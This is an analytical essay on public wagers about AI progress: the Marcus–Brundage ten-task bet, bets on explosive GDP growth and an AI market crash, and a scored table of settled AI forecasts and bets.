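These figures assume that the remaining tasks are independent. But a model that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay too, which lowers the chances of a bettor who needs only one of them. If tasks 7, 8 and 9 always succeeded or failed together, the last figure would go back up to 91%.

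In a January 2025 post reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*, Alexander agreed with Besiroglu and others that Brundage had "let Gary off too easily". Marcus's public statements made modern AI sound like hype, but the bet was about whether it would soon do Nobel-level science. Alexander imagined an AI that made a Nobel-level discovery in 2026 but couldn't quite write a Pulitzer-quality book. Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists, even though most people would have put progress that fast at around the 95th percentile of their forecasts.

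This is a good objection to how people might use a Marcus win, but a weaker one to the bet itself, because Brundage chose to offer those odds on his own forecast. He and Marcus agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI, but not that seven would be evidence of a dead end.

### "Caliber", "bug-free" and 20 out of 20

The terms don't define "Pulitzer-caliber" or "Oscar-caliber". Prizewinners vary a lot in quality, so the judges could compare a machine's novel with the best winner they remember or with the weakest. One reader suggested mixing unfamiliar AI texts with award-winning books and asking people to pick out the AI texts. This would stop judges from marking a book down because they knew a machine wrote it, but a competent imitation of a prizewinner could go undetected without deserving a prize.

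Another reader complained that the bet was open to cherry-picking, because even an unreliable system will occasionally produce a legal brief with no invented cases. Of the ten tasks, only 2 and 6 include the word "reliably". For the others, the judges will have to decide how many attempts a system gets and how many must succeed. Marcus would presumably want a high success rate, since unreliability is his main complaint about AI.

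"Bug-free" is an extremely demanding standard if the judges take it literally. If a program averages one bug per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is about 1 in 22,000. Even a 50% chance would require an average of about one bug per 14,400 lines. Human programmers would rarely meet that standard on a first version either. The difficulty also depends on the program and the language. A reader pointed out that an operating-system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of the blogging site Substack, and that the same number of lines can accomplish far more in some languages than in others.

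Task 10 originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, meaning any proof in the literature. Litt objected to how the challenge was set up, and he and Davis worked out a narrower test. A computer can check a proof only if it can also check every earlier theorem the proof relies on, and mathematicians have translated only part of their literature into libraries of checked results. A system that had to formalize one short paper might therefore have to formalize several long ones first.

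The revised test uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system must get all 20 right. The papers may cite only theorems and definitions that are already in the libraries, or that a reader can trace back to them through a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage have not set that limit.

Passing requires a perfect score, so a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance, and one that succeeds on 99% would have an 82% chance. But unlike a novelist, a system can check its own work in this task, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step. It can keep trying until the whole proof goes through. The remaining risk is that it mistranslates the theorem and gives a valid proof of something else. If the cost ceiling covers the whole task, the system has $50,000 of computing and half a week of human help for each paper.

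### Where the ten tasks stand

Marcus wrote on September 2, 2026, that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". On a more generous count at the start of December, AI has probably achieved one task, and Brundage could argue for four others.

| Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Movies | Not shown |
| 2. Novels | Arguable |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Arguable |
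| 4. Video games | Not shown |
| 5. Legal briefs | Arguable |
| 6. Bug-free code | Not shown |
| 7. Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown |
| 8. Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown |
| 9. Nobel-caliber discoveries | Arguable |
| 10. Formal proofs | Met, probably |

Reading novels is AI's strongest task of the first four. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could "perhaps" pass it at the end of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The judges would need novels so new that the model couldn't have read reviews of them, and questions whose answers aren't stated in the text.

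Movies are harder to judge because the model also has to follow what appears only on the screen. In early 2025 one of Marcus's readers asked OpenAI's o1 whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, and reported that it answered wrongly. The movie implies the murder without showing it, most clearly when the killer checks the soles of his shoes. But o1 was answering from text, nearly two years ago, about a movie that people have discussed for years. A fair test would show a current model a new release. Knowing when to laugh may be the easier half of that task, since the judges could compare the model's timing with an audience's.

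For obituaries and legal briefs, the main question is whether the system makes things up. In September Marcus named this first among the things that people can usually avoid and machines can't. Both tasks still look manageable within the bet's budget of ten person-weeks. A team could use that time to build a second system that checks every name, date and citation before anyone sees the text, and one reader of the announcement predicted that such a checker might be enough for tasks 3 and 5. It is easy to look up whether a case exists but harder to establish whether a brief is persuasive, and the law-school grades OpenAI's o3 received are only indirect evidence of that.

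Task 4 requires competence at "almost any" new video game, so a model that can finish one famous game hasn't done it. The task also has a time limit, so an AI that needs thousands of attempts would fail even if it ended up playing better than a person who learned the game in a few minutes. The judges could run a convincing test in a week with a dozen unreleased games, so this is one of the easier tasks to settle.

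### Code

AI systems can easily write 10,000 lines of code, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the results still need a lot of correction. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a researcher asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the interactive web interface for a complex economic model. The result worked, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that the researcher couldn't use it. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027, which is almost exactly Brundage's deadline.

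AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October report by Ars Technica on a study of coding agents. The agents produced more code, but companies didn't finish more software, because people still had to review all the code. If the code were reliably free of bugs, companies could eventually drop most of that review. They might keep reviewing for a while out of caution, so the study is only indirect evidence of how buggy the code is.

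Task 6 starts with a non-expert describing what they want in ordinary language. No proof checker can confirm that a program does what its user had in mind, and many of the bugs people complain about are misunderstandings of what the user wanted. An enthusiastic judge might still point to AI-written proofs, which are also code. When a proof checker accepts 76,000 lines, every step in them is valid, and few human-written programs of that length have a comparable guarantee.

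### Books and screenplays

Brundage's case is weakest on tasks 7 and 8. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on a set of AI forecasts from August of that year, included a related test in which an AI had to produce a game from a one-paragraph prompt. The game could be either an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as the well-regarded *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Sol and Fable, two of the models the forecaster consulted, both answered that AI clearly could not do this yet. Games differ from novels, but both require a writer to keep a long story coherent and interesting, and these games set a lower standard than a Pulitzer-winning book.

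People already advertise some visual novels on the game store Steam as almost entirely AI-made, though the forecaster suspected that most had needed more human help than one prompt. That would matter to the judges, because an author who picks the best of 50 drafts and asks for changes to each chapter is doing a large part of the work.

The director and screenwriter Paul Schrader predicted in 2025 that the first AI feature film was only two years away. Such a film wouldn't necessarily help Brundage, because its script could be bad. The terms require whole books and screenplays, so a good scene or short story wouldn't be enough. Task 7 requires both fiction and nonfiction, and prizewinning nonfiction often depends on interviews and archival research that a system without a body can't easily do.

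### Would the judges count mathematics?

Brundage's best argument for task 9 comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems resolved hundreds of open problems and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and several mathematicians said that the best results deserved a Fields Medal. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but rejecting the results for that reason would be pedantic, because "Nobel-caliber" describes a level of achievement and the judges have broad discretion.

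The words "scientific" and "paradigm-shifting" are more serious obstacles. A scientific discovery usually reveals something about the physical world, which a proof doesn't. And a machine's proof of a conjecture that most mathematicians already believed confirms their picture of the subject more than it overturns it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* collected. He thought AGI was three to five years away. His standard for it was a system that could arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew, or come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, so proving the existing one wouldn't be enough.

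Some of the other results fit "paradigm-shifting" better. The counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture showed that mathematicians had been wrong about what was possible, and a disproof changes more minds than an expected proof does. It is still debatable whether the result changed a paradigm or only one belief about points on a plane.

The Riemann proof may not meet the limit on human involvement, because Alpöge's contribution to it is unclear. OpenAI's October results fit the limit better, but most are less famous.

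The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or it could be a clever use of Lean, the proof-checking language, and artificial training data, with no general ability. He complained that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure, the model's architecture or how often it failed. We now know that the model failed on about nine in ten of the problems. His question about generality is still a good one, because mathematics is unusual in letting a machine check its own answers easily. But task 9 is about whether AI can make great discoveries, and a discovery is no less great if the system that made it can't do other things, such as write a novel. Generality matters for the separate rule against using ten unrelated systems.

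When the bet was announced at the end of 2024, a reader suggested that a specialized system like AlphaFold might satisfy task 9. AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It is a worse candidate than the mathematics because people chose the problem, designed the system for it and interpreted the results, which is much more than the "little or no human involvement" the task allows. Marcus had also quoted the Berkeley professor Jennifer Listgarten, who said that protein structure was arguably the only challenge in biology, or possibly in all the sciences, that DeepMind could have solved so successfully.

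A panel of mathematicians would probably accept the 2026 results for task 9, but a panel of laboratory scientists might well not. Both men have to approve the judges, so they may argue about this before the panel exists.

### Formal proofs

The evidence for task 10 is stronger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week of the Riemann proof, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. To shorten a formal proof this much, a system has to find simpler arguments and reuse results that the longer version proved repeatedly, rather than just fill in routine steps, and the checker must still accept every line.

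This was not exactly Task 10 of the bet, which requires turning a paper written for human readers into code. The Riemann proof began as code, and the version for human readers came afterwards and was almost unreadable. Turning a paper into code is difficult mainly because mathematicians skip steps, describe results as clear when they take a page of calculation, and rely on conventions that readers in their field know.

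OpenAI's October release is closer to the task, because 42% of its results, or roughly 155, had both a written paper and a complete formal proof. The same model presumably produced both, so it didn't have to interpret another author's shortcuts. The other 58% had no complete formal proof, which would be a problem for a test that allows no failures. But the release doesn't show how many of those the model tried to formalize, or how many it could have formalized with $50,000 for each.

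Nobody appears to have run the 20-paper test. Judges could run it quickly once they had agreed on the papers and the limit on background reading, and a current system would probably pass or come very close. In January 2025 forecasters gave AI a 90% chance of gaining this ability before 2030, which now looks too cautious.

### What the bettors say now

Marcus has not softened his forecast. At the end of 2025, he predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. He scored 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including the prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks that year. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked that prediction correct. In September 2025, traders had put the chance of AI solving more than four tasks at 28%, according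 to a listing beside Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

Marcus's count of "approximately zero" came a month before OpenAI's October release and more than two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it leaves out the best evidence for tasks 9 and 10. In November he wrote mostly about money, arguing that AI might be improving but perhaps not fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He could be right about that and still lose to Brundage, because the bet doesn't depend on profits. On December 7, Anadolu's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reported that Marcus had told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding.

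*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast as "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". This suggests real confidence, though "very roughly" and "most respects" are less definite than odds of 10:1. A system could be superhuman in most respects and still complete only seven of the ten tasks.

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%, based on 54 forecasters. At those probabilities, Brundage had an expected loss of about $16,300. A fair bet would have required Marcus to stake nearly $10,000 for every $2,000 Brundage staked, but Brundage, whom the forecasters considered less likely to win, had staked more than Marcus.

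That 17% is almost two years old, and it may have been too low even then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. In 2025 Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If that happened six months late, it would still meet Brundage's deadline, but if it happened a year late, it might not.

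In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year, but added, "We also might not." If it did arrive, it could probably do most of tasks 1 to 6. Brundage could then win without a great book or screenplay, but only if the judges accepted all eight other tasks, including 9 and 10. For that route alone to give him his 91%, each of the eight would need to be about 99% likely. He is still more likely to lose than to win, mainly because one buggy program or one skeptical judge could leave him needing a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

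## Bets on economic effects, 2023–2026

A win for Brundage would show that AI can do very demanding work, but not that the work has made anyone richer. Companies may take years to reorganize around a new ability, and customers may not want much more of what it produces. As AI passed more tests of ability, several skeptics argued that economic effects were what mattered and began to bet on those instead.

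In July 2023, a few months after GPT-4 got an A on his midterm, Caplan wrote that Barnett would probably win their exam bet, then made a second bet with him on economic growth. The economist Benjamin Moll conceded more about AI's abilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), he and Imas described themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and thought the explosion in capabilities was already happening. They still called growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and thought 4–5% was a more reasonable baseline.

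Some economists doubted all along that AI would have large economic effects, so they haven't changed the subject like skeptics who used to say that machines couldn't pass exams and now say that exams never mattered. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP (the value of everything the country produces) over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30% in a single year.

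### Fifteen percent in a year

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet against Tom Cohen, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism. They negotiated on X, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier.

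Across three separate bets, the yes side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, which is 4:1 odds and a break-even probability of 20%. MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho, who stakes $200,000 in total. Tabarrok, who called betting a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

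Moll posted the rule about the peak, which keeps his side from losing because of a quick recovery from a recession. Suppose real GDP per person falls from $70,000 to $60,000 in a deep recession and returns to $70,000 a year later, a rise of 16.7%. The yes side would win if the test compared each quarter with the same quarter a year before, although people would be no richer than before the recession. Under the actual terms, GDP per person would have to reach $80,500 for the yes side to win.

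The rule would hardly hurt the yes side in a real boom. If GDP per person grew 30% in the year after the bottom of that recession, it would reach $78,000. It would then need to grow only another 3%, which would happen within a quarter at that pace.

MacAskill posted the rule that only humans count in the population, which protects the yes side. If output rose by 20% in a country of 350 million people, but the government had started to count 100 million AI systems as residents, official output per head would fall by about 7%. With only humans counted, it would rise by 20%.

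The bettors will settle the bet using official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Unless a release shows a qualifying quarter sooner, the bet runs until early 2034, when the bureau should publish its first figures for the last quarter of 2033. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the bureau drops the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet. Nobody is holding the money for the more than seven years the bet could run, so each winner will have to trust the loser to pay.

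All the amounts rise with consumer prices, but this doesn't offset the lower value of a dollar to winners who have become rich. If Albanie and Cohen would value a dollar half as much after explosive growth, their break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity. In such a world, the money might be more useful to the charity, or it might arrive too late to help.

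The no side can win even if its general view of the economy is badly wrong. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year from 2027 through 2033, it would nearly double without any quarter meeting the 15% threshold. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They consider growth that fast extremely unlikely, but the yes side would lose the bet at nearly any rate in that range.

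### From ability to output

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, output comes from workers and capital, such as machines and buildings. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. In the simplest version, the growth rate is then:

*g* = *s* × *y* − *d*

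Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *y* is what a dollar of capital produces in a year, and *d* is the rate at which capital wears out. If people invest 25% of output and capital wears out at 5% a year, growth of 15% requires each dollar of capital to produce 80 cents a year. At 35 cents, which is closer to what capital produces in the US today, growth would be just under 4%. So even complete automation doesn't produce explosive growth in this model unless technology also makes capital much more productive.

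Moll and Imas think that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

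The assumption about spending is the least obvious. Suppose AI automates an industry that accounts for 20% of spending, and each year the industry doubles its output while its prices fall by three-quarters. Customers then spend half as much on its products each year, so the industry shrinks as a share of the economy. If nothing else grows, an index that averages old and new prices, as the official one does, would show the economy growing by about 13% in the first year, 7% in the second and 4% in the third. People would spend the money they saved on things AI can't yet make, such as houses on scarce land or the company of other people, and those would then limit growth.

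A list of conditions that must all hold can make any outcome look unlikely. If the five conditions were independent, each would need a probability of only 72% for their joint probability to reach the bet's 20%. They aren't independent, since an AI that automates research would probably speed up automation elsewhere. And cyberattacks could reduce growth without reducing it below 15%. The list describes well what could go wrong for the yes side, but it doesn't establish that the odds should be worse than 4:1.

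They also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would double incomes in that time, and 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich. This is a useful check on someone who predicts decades of rapid growth, but MacAskill's side needs only one year of it to win.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Because the bet is about GDP per person, even slight population growth would leave the extreme path just short of the threshold in 2030, though the yes side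 would have three more years. These scenarios are not forecasts, but they show how much would have to change for MacAskill to win.

People who assume the same AI abilities still disagree about economic growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks that people do, while his opponent, Matt Clancy, gave 10–20%. Even a perfect test of what AI can do would not have settled most of their disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

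One such starting point is the choice of historical period. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that growth in GDP per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years, but that growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. Someone who starts from the shorter period will find a year of 15% growth almost unbelievable. The longer period makes another acceleration easier to imagine, though it is little help in predicting whether one will come by 2033.

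### Thirty percent, fourfold or half

Davidson defined explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Barnett used the same threshold in two bets in July 2023, both running until January 1, 2043. He wins if world output in any year is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. He can also win his bet with Ted Sanders, who thought there was very little chance of such a boom, if world energy consumption rises by 30%. Energy use might reveal a boom that economic statistics miss, such as a huge expansion of data centers whose output is hard to price.

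Caplan left the energy clause out of his own bet with Barnett. Both of Barnett's opponents agreed to measure the stakes in shares of large American companies. If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him the current value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 index in July 2023, against $500 from Barnett, because Caplan thought $2,000 in cash would be trivial after explosive growth. Shares would probably be worth far more if Barnett won, so his payout would remain more significant in a richer world than the inflation-adjusted stakes in Albanie and Cohen's bet.

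Barnett argued that software is cheap to copy and that computer chips take much less time to make than children take to raise, so a workforce of AI systems could grow very quickly and improve itself as it grew. Caplan replied that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way. He thought the political ones were the worst, since builders can wait a decade for permits and no AI could be persuasive enough to get every regulator to step aside.

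Caplan asked how world output could "more than double in a year" under those conditions, but Barnett needs only 30% growth to win. A reader objected that countries with slow regulators could lose out to the others. That is a reasonable answer to Caplan, but a few permissive countries would have to grow very fast to raise world output by 30%. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output at market prices, so it would have to grow by about 120% in a year if every other country stood still. US growth of 15%, which would be enough for MacAskill to win, would add only about 4% to world output.

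Karnofsky expected dramatic change but didn't know whether it would be good or bad. He therefore wins his "feast or famine" bet with Caplan if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. He believed his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period. The famine condition doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic could also win the bet for him.

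| Bet | What the yes side needs | Deadline | Stakes, yes side against no side | Yes side's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use more than 30% above its previous peak year | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output more than 30% above its previous peak year | January 1, 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% |
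| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person at least 15% above its peak of a year or more earlier | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

Karnofsky's bet depends on how much world output grows in total over 20 years, whereas Barnett's two bets depend on a burst of growth. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year. If output grew at that rate every year, Karnofsky would win and Barnett would lose both of his bets. If it instead grew by 31% in one year and 3% in each of the others, Barnett would win both and Karnofsky would lose, because output would have risen only about 2.3-fold.

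The Karnofsky bet also treats official statistics differently. Caplan promised to judge what world output "conceptually" was, and to count production that statisticians might leave out, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not capture everything people gain from AI. If a free chatbot replaces paid legal advice, for example, measured output can fall while its users are better off. Caplan can correct for some omissions, but Karnofsky has to trust his judgment. MacAskill's side doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgment about output, but it could lose because of something the official figures miss.

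### The bet on a crash

In the 2025 bet described by Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the skeptic took the yes side. Ellen bet that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. He staked $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000, for a break-even probability of 17%. They defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
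- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has a quarter through the end of 2026 with data-center revenue below $8.5 billion.

Ellen lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 25%, which still made the bet worth an expected $2,500 to him. He later lowered it to 12.5%, which implied an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse for company-specific reasons such as fraud.

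The revenue test didn't fit Ellen's forecast very well. He expected a crash by 2029, and thought investors might pull out while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions. He had suggested measuring investment instead, but the two men couldn't find a measure they both trusted. One large funding round could distort venture capital figures, and a company's managers might keep its official valuation high by not selling shares at a lower price. Ellen accepted the revenue criteria partly because he had asked for long odds.

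Revenue then rose far above the thresholds. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion by February 2026. By about the end of that month, both companies had probably also passed their thresholds for all of 2026. Nvidia can satisfy only one criterion, so Ellen could now win only if OpenAI or Anthropic had to correct its accounts drastically. Abramovitch asked Ellen to pay early.

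This shows that customers were willing to pay for AI, but not that the companies could cover their costs, which was Ellen's main doubt, or that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive.

### Waiting for the results

So far the national statistics look much more ordinary than the companies' revenues. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, discussed this at Harvard in September 2026, when productivity hadn't jumped and US unemployment was 4.1% (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). He said the benefits come later because companies must first pay to reorganize their data and their work. He estimated that current models, as people now use them, could raise annual growth in labor productivity by 1.8 percentage points. Added to growth of about 2%, that comes close to Moll's baseline and is far below 15%. The estimate leaves out any improvement in the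 models.

*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* describes a wager between Manheim and Grilo, who had earlier bet Colbourn that AI would not kill everyone. Grilo pays $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027, and otherwise Manheim pays $1,000 in January 2028. At these stakes, Manheim breaks even on average if he has a one-in-three chance of winning. He took the bet partly because he expected faster progress in AI and partly because he feared a recession and distrusted US economic policy. A win for Manheim would not show how many of the job losses AI caused.

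The growth bets clearly show that the bettors disagree about whether, and how quickly, AI's abilities will turn into economic output. Their main drawback is that they take so long to settle. Unless the yes side wins early, Moll's bet will be settled in 2034 and Caplan's bets in the 2040s, long after governments have had to decide how to tax and regulate AI and students have chosen careers.

Bettors could add earlier thresholds, such as US growth above 4% per person in 2028, but that would help only if they also disagreed about 2028. Someone who expects a slow start followed by a sudden boom might give nearly the same probability as Moll for that year, so the result would be weak evidence about which of them was right about 2033. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same problem in 2021.

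## What the settled bets show about calibration

Nobody can score the growth bets yet, but people have settled or conceded about a dozen earlier bets on AI, and in two more one side already expects to lose. The odds below give the yes side's stake first.

| Made | Claim | Yes side | No side | Odds | Outcome | Time taken, out of time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Program beats Levy at chess | McCarthy, Michie, Papert, Kozdrowicki | Levy | 1:1 | No side won | 10 of 10 years |
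| 1974 | Program masters a rook endgame | CHAOS programmers | Levy | Unknown | No side won | 1 of 1 year |
| 1977 | Program masters a rook endgame | Arlazarov | Levy | Vodka against Scotch | Yes side won | About 1 year, deadline unknown |
| 1979 | Program beats Levy at chess | McCracken | Levy | 1:1 | No side won | 5 of 5 years |
| 1997 | Program beats Tromp at Go | Cook | Tromp | Apparently 1:1 | No side won | 13 of 13 years |
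| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Superforecasters | Yudkowsky | Unknown | Yes side won | Probably weeks |
| 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Christiano | No money | Yes side won | 44 of 49 months |
| 2022 | Two of seven milestones by 2026 | Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu | 1:1 | No side conceded | 11 and 20 of 45 months |
| 2022 | Two of seven milestones by 2030 | Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | 3:1 | No side conceded | 11 and 20 of 93 months |
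| 2022 | Image model draws three of five scenes | Alexander | Vitor | 1:1 | Yes side won | 36 of 36 months |
| 2023 | AI gets A's on five of six midterms | Barnett | Caplan | 1:1 | Caplan expects to lose | 3 of 72 months |
| 2023 | Olympiad gold by 2026 | Kelvin | Vassar | $500, other stake unknown | Yes side apparently won | About 2 years |
| 2025 | AI writes top research papers | Besiroglu | Litt | 1:3 | No side conceded | 17 of 60 months |
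| 2025 | AI market crashes by end of 2026 | Ellen | Abramovitch | 1:5 | Ellen expects to lose | Due this month |

Where both members of a pair conceded, the last column gives both dates. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their credibility, but they published numerical forecasts, which are easier to score than most of the bets for money.

### Two lesser-known bets

The second olympiad bet was between Michael Vassar and a LessWrong user named Kelvin. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, they arranged it on Twitter and used the terms of a Metaculus question, except that a company could keep its winning model closed. The AI had to take the most recent olympiad, so nobody could train it on the answers. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute.

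A commenter gave an AI that hadn't trained on old contest questions a 30–35% chance of success. Others found that restriction ridiculous, since human contestants practice on old questions too. When a Google system reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, Kelvin wrote that he was very likely to win. The gold medals of July 2025 appear to have met his terms, though whether Vassar paid is unconfirmed.

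Besiroglu also made a bet with Mike Knoop that Manifold described as "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis". Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a system adapts to problems it hasn't seen. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, while program synthesis builds a new program for each task. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that deep learning alone was not enough, so Besiroglu presumably bet that it was.

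The scores at the time favored Knoop. GPT-3 had scored 0 on the puzzles and GPT-4o 5%, while trying out large numbers of small programs had reached up to 50% years earlier. Then OpenAI's o3 did very well, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* attributed to its ability to recombine what it knew into a new program for each puzzle. The organization called this program synthesis. But o3 is also a deep-learning model, so both men could have counted the result in their favor, depending on how they had worded the bet.

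In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. The bet's terms and outcome remain unconfirmed, so it can't count in either man's favor.

### Who won, and how early

Before 2016, people betting against the milestone won four of the five bets, all on games. Levy won three of those four. He lost only the endgame bet with Arlazarov, which was on the narrowest claim a program had met by then.

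Since 2021 the yes side has won, or will probably win, all seven bets on what AI can do. Several ended years before the deadline, but most of those ended because the skeptics conceded, so they are weak evidence that the skeptics' dates were far too late. If Barnett and Besiroglu had waited for models to meet the terms, they would have lost the 2026 bet after 39 of its 45 months. Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast came true after 44 of 49 months, and Alexander won on the last day.

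In these three cases the yes side was right only narrowly, and it would have lost all three bets if the bettors had set the deadlines a year earlier. Litt's bet is the clear exception, because OpenAI's October 2026 release probably met its terms after only 19 of 60 months.

Proponents' worst predictions are missing from the table because nobody bet on them. Musk never answered Marcus's offer to bet on whether AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus would have won. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* estimated the real share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies deployed. Mowshowitz had said he would bet against Amodei's prediction.

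AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 of the most prominent predictions, and two AI models check its verdicts. By September it had settled five, four of them as misses, including Musk's, Amodei's and a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counted this as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject his advice but weaker evidence against his prediction, since hospitals might need more radiologists even if a machine read scans better than they did.

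The only hit was olympiad gold, which AI Forecast Ledger credited to Yudkowsky even though he had given it only a 16% chance. Unlike a list of hits and misses, the log score takes that probability into account.

### Scoring the bettors

Few bettors have stated an actual probability. These are the ones who did, or whose probability follows closely from what they said:

| Forecaster | What happened | Probability given to it | Score in bits |
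|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI won olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | log₂ 0.16 = −2.64 |
| Christiano | AI won olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 |
| Christiano | No AI solved the hardest olympiad problem | 96% | log₂ 0.96 = −0.06 |
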